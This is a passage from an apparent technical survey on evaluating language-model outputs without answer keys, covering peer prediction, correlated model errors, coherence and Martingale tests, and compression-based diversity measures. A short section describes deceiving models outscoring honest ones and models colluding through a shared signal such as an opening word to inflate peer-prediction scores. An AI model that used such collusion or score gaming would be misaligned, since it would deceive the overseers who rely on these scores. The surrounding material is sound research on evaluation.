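Ordinary mutual information has no fixed upper limit, which makes large values hard to confirm. If no text in a sample appears twice, the sample can't show whether the texts came from thousands of possibilities or vastly more, and the mutual information could be very different in the two cases. By Robertson and Koyejo's theorem, an overseer who knows nothing about the distribution and wants a lower bound that almost certainly holds can usually certify no more than about 18 bits from 100 pairs. Certifying 100 bits would take roughly 250 trillion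 pairs. Under the same theorem, 100 pairs could be enough to certify almost any total variation distance up to 1.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the theorem covers only overseers that use the pattern of repeated texts. A critic that reads the texts has much more information. The score's practical advantage is that it needs only two error rates. With 400 pairs of each kind, the standard error of each rate is at most 2.5 percentage points.

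The researchers tested the score on translations, summaries and reviews of scientific papers, across ten datasets. They gave GPT-4o-mini about 30 instructions for each task. Some asked for faithful work, some changed only the style, and others asked for distortions or minimal effort. The same model served as the critic and, with a different prompt, as a judge of quality.

The score separated the good responses from the bad ones in all ten datasets. The average gap was more than 5 standard deviations, compared with about 3.5 for a judge that could read the source and 0.3 for one that couldn't. These gaps come from averages over many comparisons. When individual pairs were compared, the probability that two faithful responses ranked above a pair with one faithful and one distorted response was between 0.70 and 0.77 for translations and summaries, and only 0.54 for scientific reviews.

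On two of the datasets, one of book translations and one of medical summaries, the judge given the source separated good responses from bad ones more widely than the same-source score did. This was true whether GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.3 70B served as critic and judge.

### Judges without a reference

A judge that can't see the source has the same problem as a rater who can't check the facts. In three of the ten datasets, the judge without the source actually preferred the distorted and low-effort responses on average. The news summaries show how this can happen. In the table, a judge's score is the share of comparisons that a type of summary won:

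| Summary | Same-source score | Judge with the article | Judge without the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Faithful, by the model | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| With altered facts | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| With invented hints of a conspiracy | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Both judges scored the fabricated conspiracies far above the human summaries. Length may be part of the reason, since the human summaries averaged 43 words and the model's faithful ones 106, and the prompt included an instruction to value detail. Access to the article helped the judge detect altered facts, but its scores for human writing stayed low.

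The same-source score barely separated the human summaries from the conspiracies either, at 0.64 against 0.62. A summary that adds a hidden agenda can still keep the article's names and events, so the critic can easily match it to other summaries. Among reviews of scientific papers, those with altered experimental results scored 0.89, higher than the 0.82 for genuine human reviews. The score detects missing or changed information well but can't reliably detect false additions.

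Robertson and Koyejo also disguised the responses in four ways, such as flipping the case of letters at regular intervals. On one set of summaries, the same-source score's accuracy on individual pairs fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76, while the judge without the source stayed close to chance. But all four disguises raised the average same-source score. Flipping case raised it by 0.07, even though it adds no information about the source. The data processing inequality limits the true amount of shared information but not a critic's estimate of it, which can rise or fall with the surface of the text.

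### Shared mistakes

Answers can predict each other because they describe the same world or because they repeat the same error. Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and two models copy their answers from an encyclopedia that is right about 60% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. Each model's answer predicts the other's perfectly, so the answers share 1 bit per claim, although each answer carries only 0.03 bits about the truth. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 82% of claims and share 0.32 bits per claim, so the models that copy would score about three times as high.

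Language models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak participants with strong ones may therefore make the remaining errors less independent.

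The overlap persists in newer tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Shared mistakes also distort the scores when a judge marks other models against its own answers. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, and another model is wrong on the same 20 and on 10 more. On 12 of the shared 20, the model gives the same wrong answer as the judge. The judge marks 82 of the model's answers as correct, although only 70 are. It would mark only 80 of a perfect model's answers as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this pattern in real models, with judges overrating models less accurate than themselves and underrating more accurate ones.

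Prelec's rule is meant to find the right answer when the majority is wrong, but it works only if a minority knows the answer and expects others to get it wrong. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on five open models, along with majority voting and several ways of weighting votes. None of these methods consistently beat a single answer. On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the exam's creators had screened out questions that leading models could already answer. On other tests, reversing the rule did no better than chance.

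The models were better at predicting other models' answers than at identifying the correct ones. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that models agreed when there was no correct answer. They showed models strings of 32 random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models had a Cohen's kappa as high as 0.35. Since kappa corrects for how often each model chooses each letter overall, those models must have been responding to the strings in similar ways. A method that rewards shared information would also reward this kind of agreement.

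These experiments don't refute the theorems, which guarantee honest reports rather than accurate ones. A model that repeats a popular misconception it believes is still reporting honestly. More participants would help only if some of them had learned about the world from different sources.

### Coordinated answers and useless overlap

The theorem for a shared prior applies when one participant changes strategy while the others stay honest. When several participants deceive together, the results depend on the expert. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four models with one, two or three deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceivers scored higher than the honest models once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, the honest models still scored higher against two deceivers, but the results were mixed with three.

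If all respondents give the same answer and predict that they will, the Bayesian Truth Serum gives each of them a score of zero. Training can still get stuck in this state, because equal rewards don't push a model toward other answers. This happened in two of the training runs by Mytsyk and colleagues. Models could also collude more subtly by using a shared signal, such as opening with "Certainly" whenever a question has an even number of words. If half of all questions do, the signal adds one bit of shared information to every answer but no information about the subject. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the models are adding a shared pattern rather than altering the information they already have.

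Information that is honestly shared may still be useless to a reader. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that a model could raise its score by including as many details from the source as possible, but they did not test this attack. In their experiments, low-effort reviews of scientific papers scored 0.89 and faithful reviews scored 0.90.

If summaries are scored by the information they share with a second, independently written summary, no summary can score higher than a copy of the whole article. A model produces a summary by processing the source, so by the data processing inequality, the summary cannot share more information with the second one than the full source does.

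## The view that a model's beliefs can be tested for coherence

Peer prediction needs several respondents, but a tester can check a single model by comparing its answers with each other. If a model gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one of those figures is too high, and the tester knows this before anyone votes.

Coherence measures test whether a model's stated probabilities fit together and whether they change as the rules of probability require. Proponents argue that a reasoner that follows the evidence will obey these rules on any subject, even one with no answer key. A rater is unlikely to notice a violation, because it appears only when several answers are compared. Someone who reads that an event has a 60% chance of happening has no reason to object, and the model may tell a different user that the same event has a 60% chance of not happening.

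### Forecasts that contradict each other

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) check a model's answers against rules that the true answers must obey. For example, if Argentina has a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must have at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If two answers break this rule, at least one is wrong, but the rule doesn't show which.

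"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" reports tests of coherence on Leela, a chess engine that plays far better than any person who might rate it. Rotating a board without pawns or castling doesn't change the game, yet in rare cases it drastically changed Leela's estimate of who would win. The paper also reports tests of GPT-4's forecasts. In 11% of cases, the probabilities GPT-4 gave for an event and its opposite added up to a total more than 20 points away from 100%, and similarly large violations of Bayes' rule occurred in 59%. Telling GPT-4 to think about the opposite question cut the first figure to 3%, but the second rose to 69%.

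*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) puts violations of different rules on one scale by measuring how much money someone could make by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster will buy or sell, at its stated probabilities, tickets that pay $1 if a candidate wins. If it gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance, a trader can sell it a ticket on each for $1.20 in total and will pay out at most $1. A set of bets that makes money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's, probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

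Paleka and colleagues use a market in which errors near 0% and 100% cost more. If a forecaster gives an event probability $p$ and its opposite probability $q$, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.010, and forecasts of 89% and 1% give a profit of 0.057, although each pair's total is ten points away from 100%.

They applied ten rules to forecasters built on eight models from 2024. On 58% of the pairs of opposite questions taken from forecasting sites, the answers from OpenAI's o1-mini were at least as inconsistent as the 50%-and-60% pair. More consistent forecasters generally had better Brier scores, but some rules predicted those scores much better than others. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything satisfies seven of the ten rules. It breaks the rule that the probability of A, times the probability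 of B given A, equals the probability of both, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%. On questions generated from news articles, violations of the three rules it breaks had correlations of 0.63 to 0.75 with Brier scores, while the correlations for the other seven ranged from −0.36 to 0.54. A check is probably more useful if a model can't pass it by giving noncommittal answers.

Checking a few rules at a time can miss contradictions that involve many answers. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) therefore computes the largest guaranteed profit from a whole set of forecasts. The study asked 15 models, in separate sessions for each question, how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. In one case the answers were 40.0% for a small loss, 38.3% for a small gain and 81.7% for one or the other. At those odds, betting a third of a unit on each of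 the first two and a third against the last guarantees a profit of 0.011 units. The average profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase this profit tenfold.

Newer models do much better on simple rules. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that seven frontier models passed the simple checks almost everywhere. The harder test was the law of total probability. It requires the probability of an event $A$ to equal its average probability across the possible causes, weighted by how likely each cause $z$ is:

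$$P(A)=\sum_z P(A\mid z)\,P(z).$$

The models had to work out the hidden cause from records in the prompt. The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, missed by an average of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds. For a probability near 50%, that is two or three percentage points.

### Repairing the contradictions

Removing a contradiction can improve accuracy whichever outcome occurs. If a forecaster lowers both candidates' chances of winning from 60% to 50%, and one of them wins, the two Brier penalties add up to 0.50 instead of 0.52. But this gain is small, and the penalty for the winner's forecast rises from 0.16 to 0.25, so a repair can easily harm the one forecast a user cares about. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used in the adjustment but not reliably more accurate.

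Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, got better results by using the reasoning behind each forecast. For every question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite and broader or narrower versions. A forecaster based on GPT-5.1 answered each separately, then a smaller model read all the answers with their reasoning and revised the probabilities. This reduced logical inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score fell by only 2.7%.

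These results make sense if a contradiction shows that something is wrong and the reasoning helps to locate it. But Yuan and colleagues trained the smaller model on known outcomes as well as on consistency, so the results can't be attributed to coherence alone. In the same study, a language model without that training made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate, raising the Brier score by 4.0%.

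### Changes of mind that should not be predictable

Coherence also limits how beliefs can change. Suppose a forecaster thinks a bill has a 60% chance of becoming law and is waiting for a committee to vote. If the bill is going to pass, the committee will approve it 80% of the time, and if not, 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, approval should raise the forecast to 80% and rejection should lower it to 30%. The forecaster expects approval with a probability of 60%, so the average of the two possible forecasts is

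$$0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.3=0.6,$$

which is the forecast it started with. If the average were higher, the forecaster would already have reason to raise its forecast. This is the martingale property. For a belief $b$ that changes by $\Delta b$,

$$E[\Delta b\mid b]=0.$$

The forecast for the bill is more likely to rise than to fall, but the fall would be larger, and the average change is zero. The common summary, that the direction of a rational belief change can't be predicted from the prior belief, is therefore slightly imprecise.

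He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measure that needs no answer key. They record a model's belief before and after it reasons about many questions, and fit a straight line that predicts the change from the prior belief. The score is the slope of that line,

$$M=\frac{\sum_i(\Delta b_i-\overline{\Delta b})(b_i-\bar b)}{\sum_i(b_i-\bar b)^2}.$$

Take four questions:

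| Prior belief | Later belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

The numerator is 0.07 and the denominator is 0.20, so the score is 0.35. Every belief has moved further in the direction it already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, as happens when a reasoner overreacts to new evidence.

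He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models answered forecasting questions from prediction sites, assessed opinions from r/ChangeMyView (a forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments), and predicted whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, with or without instructions to be open-minded or to stick to their first view.

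With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. A score of 0.037 means that a claim the model starts out believing at 80% gains about two percentage points per reasoning step relative to one that starts at 20%, and this can add up over many steps. Asking models to consider that they might be wrong barely changed the overall average. Debate seemed to help with forecasts, where none of its 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

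On forecasts, greater entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy. Step-by-step set-ups with scores near zero did slightly better than always predicting 50%, and those with scores around 0.04 did slightly worse. These were weak forecasters, so the link may not hold for the much better systems of 2026. He and colleagues concede that they did not show the link for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

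### Perfect scores for stubborn models

A model that never updates its beliefs has a Martingale Score of zero. So does a model that predictably raises every probability by five points, because a constant change doesn't affect the slope. A clearly positive score is therefore evidence of a fault if the beliefs are measured well, but a score of zero only weakly suggests that a model follows the evidence.

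A related test detects some failures that the slope misses. For a coherent reasoner, the expected squared change in a belief $b$ equals the expected fall in its uncertainty, measured as $b(1-b)$. In the example of the bill, the expected squared change is $0.6\times0.2^2+0.4\times0.3^2=0.06$, and the uncertainty falls on average from 0.24 to 0.18. A model that moves from 60% to 90% and back again has a total squared change of 0.18 but is no more certain than when it started. A model that never changes its beliefs still passes, because both quantities are zero. To detect this failure, a tester has to supply evidence that they know should change the belief.

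### Measuring a belief

Errors in measuring the beliefs can also produce a slope. If a measurement overstates the prior belief, the next change will look too low, which tilts the line downward. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out the size of this bias. If prior beliefs have variance $V$, and each measurement adds an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, a perfectly rational reasoner will score

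$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{V+\sigma^2}$$

instead of zero. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors one of 0.05, the score is −0.06, which is larger in size than the average score for forecasts. Akke and colleagues simulated a rational reasoner and got −0.035. Their correction replaces the prior belief with the one measured a step earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the change:

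$$\tilde M=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta b_t,b_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(b_t,b_{t-1})}.$$

This brought the simulated score to 0.002.

Noise of this kind can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and may have hidden some entrenchment. The correction matters more when models appear to overreact. Akke and colleagues had five frontier models choose chemistry and biology experiments in rounds, with new results after each. The corrected slopes were still negative, so the models overreacted to the data, and entrenchment is evidently not a fixed trait of language models. The results may differ because the models in He and colleagues' study reasoned without receiving new results.

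A bigger worry about the positive scores is that He and colleagues did not measure the models' beliefs directly. A model judge, usually GPT-4o, read each chain of reasoning and gave a probability after every step. It was told to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", so the score may partly describe how a one-sided argument affects GPT-4o. Other judges, including two people who each assessed about 20 problems, gave probabilities that correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88. This agreement shows that readers respond to the reasoning in similar ways, but not that the model being tested held those beliefs.

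The judge also received the whole chain at once, so later steps could influence the probability it gave for an early one, which would push the score upward. Suppose prior beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and rational changes one of 0.1. If the judge's estimate of the prior belief is shifted a tenth of the way toward the later belief, the slope is about +0.02 instead of zero. That is more than half of the average for forecasts, but only about a fifth of the average for opinions. He and colleagues could test for this by showing the judge one step at a time.

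Even without these errors, the result of a coherence test can depend on how beliefs are measured. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in the early rounds of long interactions, beliefs read from inside a model followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs the model stated.

### Training a model to hold steady

For multiple-choice questions, a tester can read the probability of each option directly from the model, without a judge. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this while a model repeatedly answered the same question with its earlier answers in view. The model received no new information, so its average probabilities should have stayed the same, but those of Llama 3.1 8B drifted for about five answers and then settled.

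They tried two remedies. One was to start the list with a few "seed" answers that the model had given independently. The other was to train the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones, without telling it which answers were right. Combining the two with five seed answers left accuracy almost unchanged and reduced calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, on all three question sets:

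| Question set | Accuracy, asked normally | Accuracy, stabilised | Calibration error, asked normally | Calibration error, stabilised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMMLU | 61.2% | 62.2% | 0.246 | 0.157 |
| AI2-ARC | 80.5% | 80.5% | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% | 77.0% | 0.107 | 0.067 |

But steadier beliefs weren't always better calibrated. On CommonsenseQA, using five seed answers without the training reduced the drift but raised the calibration error to 0.197. Kim and colleagues note that their method stabilises a belief whether or not it is correct.

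### Judgements that predict each other

Coherence can also mean that a large set of judgements follows one idea. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use this to label data without human help. They give each example $x_i$ a label $y_i$, such as "true" or "false", and measure how well a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others:

$$\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ all the other labelled examples}).$$

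This is mutual predictability. Peer prediction rewards something similar between respondents, but here a single model supplies all the probabilities.

The labels "false, true, false, true" follow a single idea of harm when applied in order to these four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. If the model gives each label a probability of 90% given the other three, the log probabilities add up to about −0.6 bits. If the labels follow no clear idea and each gets 50%, the total is −4 bits.

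Labelling everything "true" would also be very predictable, so Wen and colleagues add simple logical rules, for example, that two opposite claims can't both be true. Their search starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, repairs contradictions and usually keeps changes that raise the score.

Models trained on the resulting labels reached 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 92.0% for models trained on the correct labels. On the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot replies, they reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on crowdworkers' labels. The answer key for the second test was a majority vote of four people, so the higher score shows that the method predicted what most raters would say better than training on single raters' labels did. It doesn't show that the method was better than raters at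 judging quality.

Better evidence comes from a task where people did badly. Five annotators guessed an author's gender from blog posts with 60% accuracy, while the method reached about 80%, the same as training on the correct labels did. The model contained useful information that human labels would have obscured.

The method can recover only ideas that already stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no existing tendency to sort poems that way, and the method did no better than chance.

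### Coherent and wrong

A pretrained model might organise its answers around what is true or around what people commonly say. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) ties the most coherent set of answers to the shortest description under the pretrained model. If the training text repeats a misconception together with the claims that support it, the whole set may be easier to predict than the truth.

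A forecaster can be certain to any degree without breaking the rules of probability. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is sure every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. If the forecaster also ignores all later prices, the forecaster's Martingale Score is zero.

A model might give a 90% probability to the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, 10% to its denial, and 95% to the weaker claim that some human structure is visible from there. These answers are consistent with each other, so a tester would have to look up the facts to find the mistake.

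## The view that the text itself should be measured

Outside checks, peer prediction and coherence tests all examine the claims in an answer. Texts also have statistical properties that have little to do with their claims, such as how often a set of answers repeats the same phrases, or how easily a given model could have predicted each word. A program that computes these properties gets the same result every time, so supporters of direct measurement see no reason to ask raters for their impressions.

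Evidence about human raters gives this view some support. People tend to call strings random when they alternate too often, and the annotators who compared proofs barely agreed on which was more verbose. In their survey *Evaluation of Text Generation*, Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) name diversity as a quality that doesn't suit human evaluation, even with many annotators. But a program needs an exact definition of what to count, and the available measures each count something slightly different.

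### Adding the model's probabilities to human ratings

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) made the argument early and clearly in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*. They showed that human evaluation does not penalise a model for low diversity, and proposed a measure called HUSE to correct this.

HUSE measures how hard it is to tell a model's sentences from people's. A classifier sorts a collection of sentences, half written by people and half by a model, into human and machine. If $E$ is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, the ideal score is $2E$. The score is 1 if the model writes exactly as people do, because the classifier can then only guess, and 0 if people and the model never write the same sentence.

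The best classifier needs only two numbers for each sentence: the probability that a person would write it and the probability that the model would. It attributes the sentence to whichever is more likely to have written it. The model's probability can be computed directly, and HUSE divides its logarithm by the sentence's length. Nobody knows the human probability, so HUSE replaces it with the average of 20 crowdworkers' ratings of how typical the sentence is. On Reddit comments, these ratings had a 0.92 correlation with how often the comments occurred. The classifier labels each sentence using the 16 others whose two numbers are most similar, and HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate.

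Suppose people would write four different headlines for a story equally often, and a model always writes the first of them. All four are good, so a classifier given only the ratings is wrong half the time, for a score of 1. A classifier also given the model's probabilities can attribute the other three headlines to people with certainty. It attributes the first to the model and is wrong only when a person wrote it, which happens with one headline in eight, so the score falls to 0.25.

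Hashimoto and colleagues found the same pattern in real models when they lowered the temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its likeliest words more strongly:

| Task | Temperature | Score from ratings alone | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Chat replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.49 |

Both models improved greatly at the lower temperature when judged by the ratings alone. Using only the ratings, the classifier misidentified 46% of the low-temperature headlines, little better than guessing, but adding the model's probabilities reduced this to 13%.

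In one case, the Buffalo Bills football team had fired Tom Donahoe, its president and general manager. Crowdworkers gave the model's headline and a journalist's headline, "NFL's Bills shake up front office", the same typicality rating of 4.3. But the model was extremely unlikely to write the journalist's version, because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to someone in that position. HUSE revealed that the model hardly ever produces this kind of headline, a problem the ratings did not show.

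Researchers can't compute HUSE for a model whose developer keeps its probabilities private. Its standard is human writing, so a model that wrote better than people would score lower, unless the comparison texts came from experts. Because the ratings only approximate the human probability, a high score doesn't prove that a model matches people, though a low score is good evidence that it differs from them.

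Hashimoto and colleagues concluded that human evaluation is adequate for models sampled at a temperature of 1, because all the models they tested at that temperature produced diverse outputs. This probably no longer holds for models trained on ratings, because typicality bias can make their outputs less diverse at any temperature.

### Judging a whole set of answers

Raters miss low diversity when they see one answer at a time, but they may notice it when they see several together. Tevet and Berant (2020) tested this in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* by asking crowdworkers to write sets of replies to the same prompt. Some had to vary the content and others had to keep it similar, but all were encouraged to vary their wording. Other crowdworkers then rated how diverse each set was.

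People were much better than any automatic measure at telling the two kinds of set apart. Measures that count repeated word sequences did poorly, partly because the study's design had writers avoid repeating words in both kinds of set. Measures based on neural networks did better.

This is the best evidence against leaving the measurement of diversity to programs, although the programs date from 2020. In pilot tests, though, people gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written, so Tevet and Berant had raters judge quality separately first and then ignore it when rating diversity. Sets of more than ten replies were too hard to judge, so a rater could notice that five replies are alike but could not estimate the diversity of a thousand.

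A program can handle the thousand if it compares meanings. One method is to sample many answers, group those that mean the same, and compute the entropy of the groups. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls in group $c$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c.$$

Two of the sets of replies in Tevet and Berant's study were to someone who asked what they had missed in the first 20 minutes. One set contained replies such as "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while the other contained five ways of saying that nothing much had happened. All five replies in each set are worded differently, so grouping them by wording gives both sets an entropy of $\log_2 5=2.32$ bits. Grouping them by meaning leaves the first set at 2.32 bits but reduces the second to zero.

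The result depends on how the program groups the replies. The first set includes both "Why do you even care?" and a question about what the latecomer was doing that was more important. If the program groups these together as reproaches, the entropy falls to 1.92 bits. Small samples also make the estimate too low. A model that gives two answers equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, but estimates from samples of five average 0.83 bits. A sample of five can't give an estimate above 2.32 bits, however varied the model's answers are.

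*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) still found little agreement between measures of wording and measures of meaning on sentences about everyday situations. Only the measures of meaning remained accurate for both good and bad writing.

### Compressing outputs with a standard program

Programs such as gzip offer a much cheaper measure. When a string has already occurred, gzip replaces it with a short reference to the earlier copy, and it gives common symbols shorter codes than rare ones. To measure repetition across a model's outputs, an evaluator joins them into one file and computes

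$$\text{compression ratio}=\frac{\text{original size}}{\text{compressed size}}.$$

A text's compression ratio is its original size divided by its compressed size, so a file of 60,000 bytes that shrinks to 24,000 has a ratio of 2.5. A higher ratio means more repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends the ratio because it is fast to compute and correlates strongly with most slower measures of repeated wording. In one comparison, people wrote stories of almost equal length either alone or with a model's help. The ratio was 2.90 for stories written alone, 2.94 for those written with GPT-3 and 3.06 for those written with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback.

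The ratio is unreliable when lengths differ, because a longer text has more earlier material to refer back to. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* applied it to 500 news articles and their summaries:

| Text | Average length, in words | Ratio, full text | Ratio, cut to equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 452 | 2.62 | 2.27 |
| First three sentences of the articles | 76 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
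| Human summaries | 52 | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| StableLM summaries | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2 summaries | 107 | 2.54 | 2.96 |
| GPT-4 summaries | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 |

The full articles appeared more repetitive than their first three sentences, but the difference disappeared once all the texts were cut to the same length. Cutting also made Llama 2 appear the most repetitive model, where StableLM had before. Llama 2's ratio rose, probably because its summaries tended to begin with similar phrases, which make up more of a short extract. Cutting is crude because it discards any repetition near the end of a long answer, and adding one very short set of texts means measuring all the others again.

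gzip can match repeated text only within the previous 32 kilobytes. Five hundred summaries of 100 words each take up roughly 300 kilobytes, so gzip can't directly match a phrase in the first summary with the same phrase in the last. Changing the order of the summaries could therefore change the compression ratio.

### Code length under a language model

gzip knows nothing about English before it opens the file. A language model does, so its code length for a text also reflects grammar, common phrases and general knowledge. To compare texts of different lengths, Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, express the code length as a percentage of the original size. If $L$ is the code length in bits and $n$ is the size of the text in bytes, each of which has 8 bits, the rate is

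$$100\times\frac{L}{8n}.$$

A 1,000-byte paragraph with a code length of 480 bits has a rate of 6%. Gemma-4-31B, the best of the 80 models in the study, averaged the same rate over 14 kinds of text.

Tan and colleagues use the rate to compare models, but one can also fix the model and compare texts. A text then gets a low rate if it was in the model's training data, whether or not it is repetitive. Tan and colleagues avoid most of this problem by collecting newly published text for each round of tests. Someone who measures a model's output has less control, because the output may reproduce a passage that the measuring model was also trained on.

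Dividing by size doesn't remove the effect of length either. Tan and colleagues measured how well three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted different parts of long scientific papers. The rate was 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points lower in the stretch from 16 to 32 kilobytes than in the second kilobyte, because the models had more earlier text to draw on. A long paper can therefore have a lower rate than a short one with the same style and density.

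### Distances between two texts

Compression can also estimate how much two texts have in common. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of text $x$, and $C(xy)$ that of $x$ followed by $y$, the normalised compression distance is

$$\frac{C(xy)-\min(C(x),C(y))}{\max(C(x),C(y))}.$$

Suppose two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes. If they have nothing in common, they compress together to about 900 bytes, and the distance is about 1. If they compress together to 600 bytes, the distance is 0.4. Two copies of the same text should have a distance of 0.

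Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, tested this and 18 other measures of distance on proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's proof multiplies all the primes on a supposedly complete list and adds 1, which gives a number with a prime factor missing from the list. Goldbach's uses a sequence of numbers that share no factors, and Furstenberg's uses topology. Nikolaou also included two variants of Euclid's proof and computed each proof's distance from the original, both for a short description in English and for a simplified formal version:

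| Proof | Distance, English text | Distance, formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Euclid's, split into a lemma and a corollary | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Euclid's, with some steps broken down further | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Goldbach's | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Furstenberg's | 0.73 | 0.65 |

In English, Euclid's proof rewritten in new words was almost as far from the original as Goldbach's different argument. The variant with extra steps was much closer because it kept most of the original wording. Texts this short contain few repeated strings unless one copies the other.

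The formal versions show a more basic failure. After simplification, Euclid's proof and the variant with a lemma were identical strings, yet their distance was 0.07 instead of zero. A compressor needs a few bytes to record that the second string repeats the first, and those bytes were a noticeable share of the total because the strings were under a kilobyte. If a string compresses to 200 bytes, 14 extra bytes produce this distance. The distance could also depend on which proof came first.

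The measure worked better as a way to rank proofs. Nikolaou repeated the test with 19 Lean proofs of three theorems, after labelling each proof as the same as, similar to or dissimilar from a basic proof. Compression distance put the three groups in the right order for all three theorems. Its average rank correlation with the labels was 0.91, the highest of any measure, although this is based on only five or six comparisons per theorem and on one person's labels. When the theorems were pooled, the correlation fell to 0.52, so a distance of 0.5 evidently doesn't indicate the same degree of similarity for different theorems.

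Nikolaou warns against rewarding a system for distance alone, since it could then earn credit for new variable names or pointless detours. What counts as the correct distance is also debatable. Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs use very different concepts, but when treated as procedures for finding a prime missing from a list, they gave the same answer on all 1,024 lists tested. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, both give 211, while Goldbach's gives 17. The match depends on how Furstenberg's proof is turned into a procedure, and another choice removes it.

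### Novelty as surprisal

A proof can also be compared with everything that came before it. Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, measures how unexpected a proof's ingredients were when it was written. The method applies to proofs in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and works as follows:

1. A program lists the earlier results and definitions that the proof uses and sorts them into families.
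2. It finds the 32 earlier theorems with the most similar statements, using only a version of the library from before the quarter in which the proof was added.
3. From the proofs of those theorems, and from the library more broadly, it estimates the probability $q(f_i)$ that a proof of such a statement would use family $f_i$.
4. It adds up the surprisals, with a weight $w_i$ that is larger for rarer ingredients:

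$$S=\sum_i w_i\left[-\log q(f_i)\right].$$

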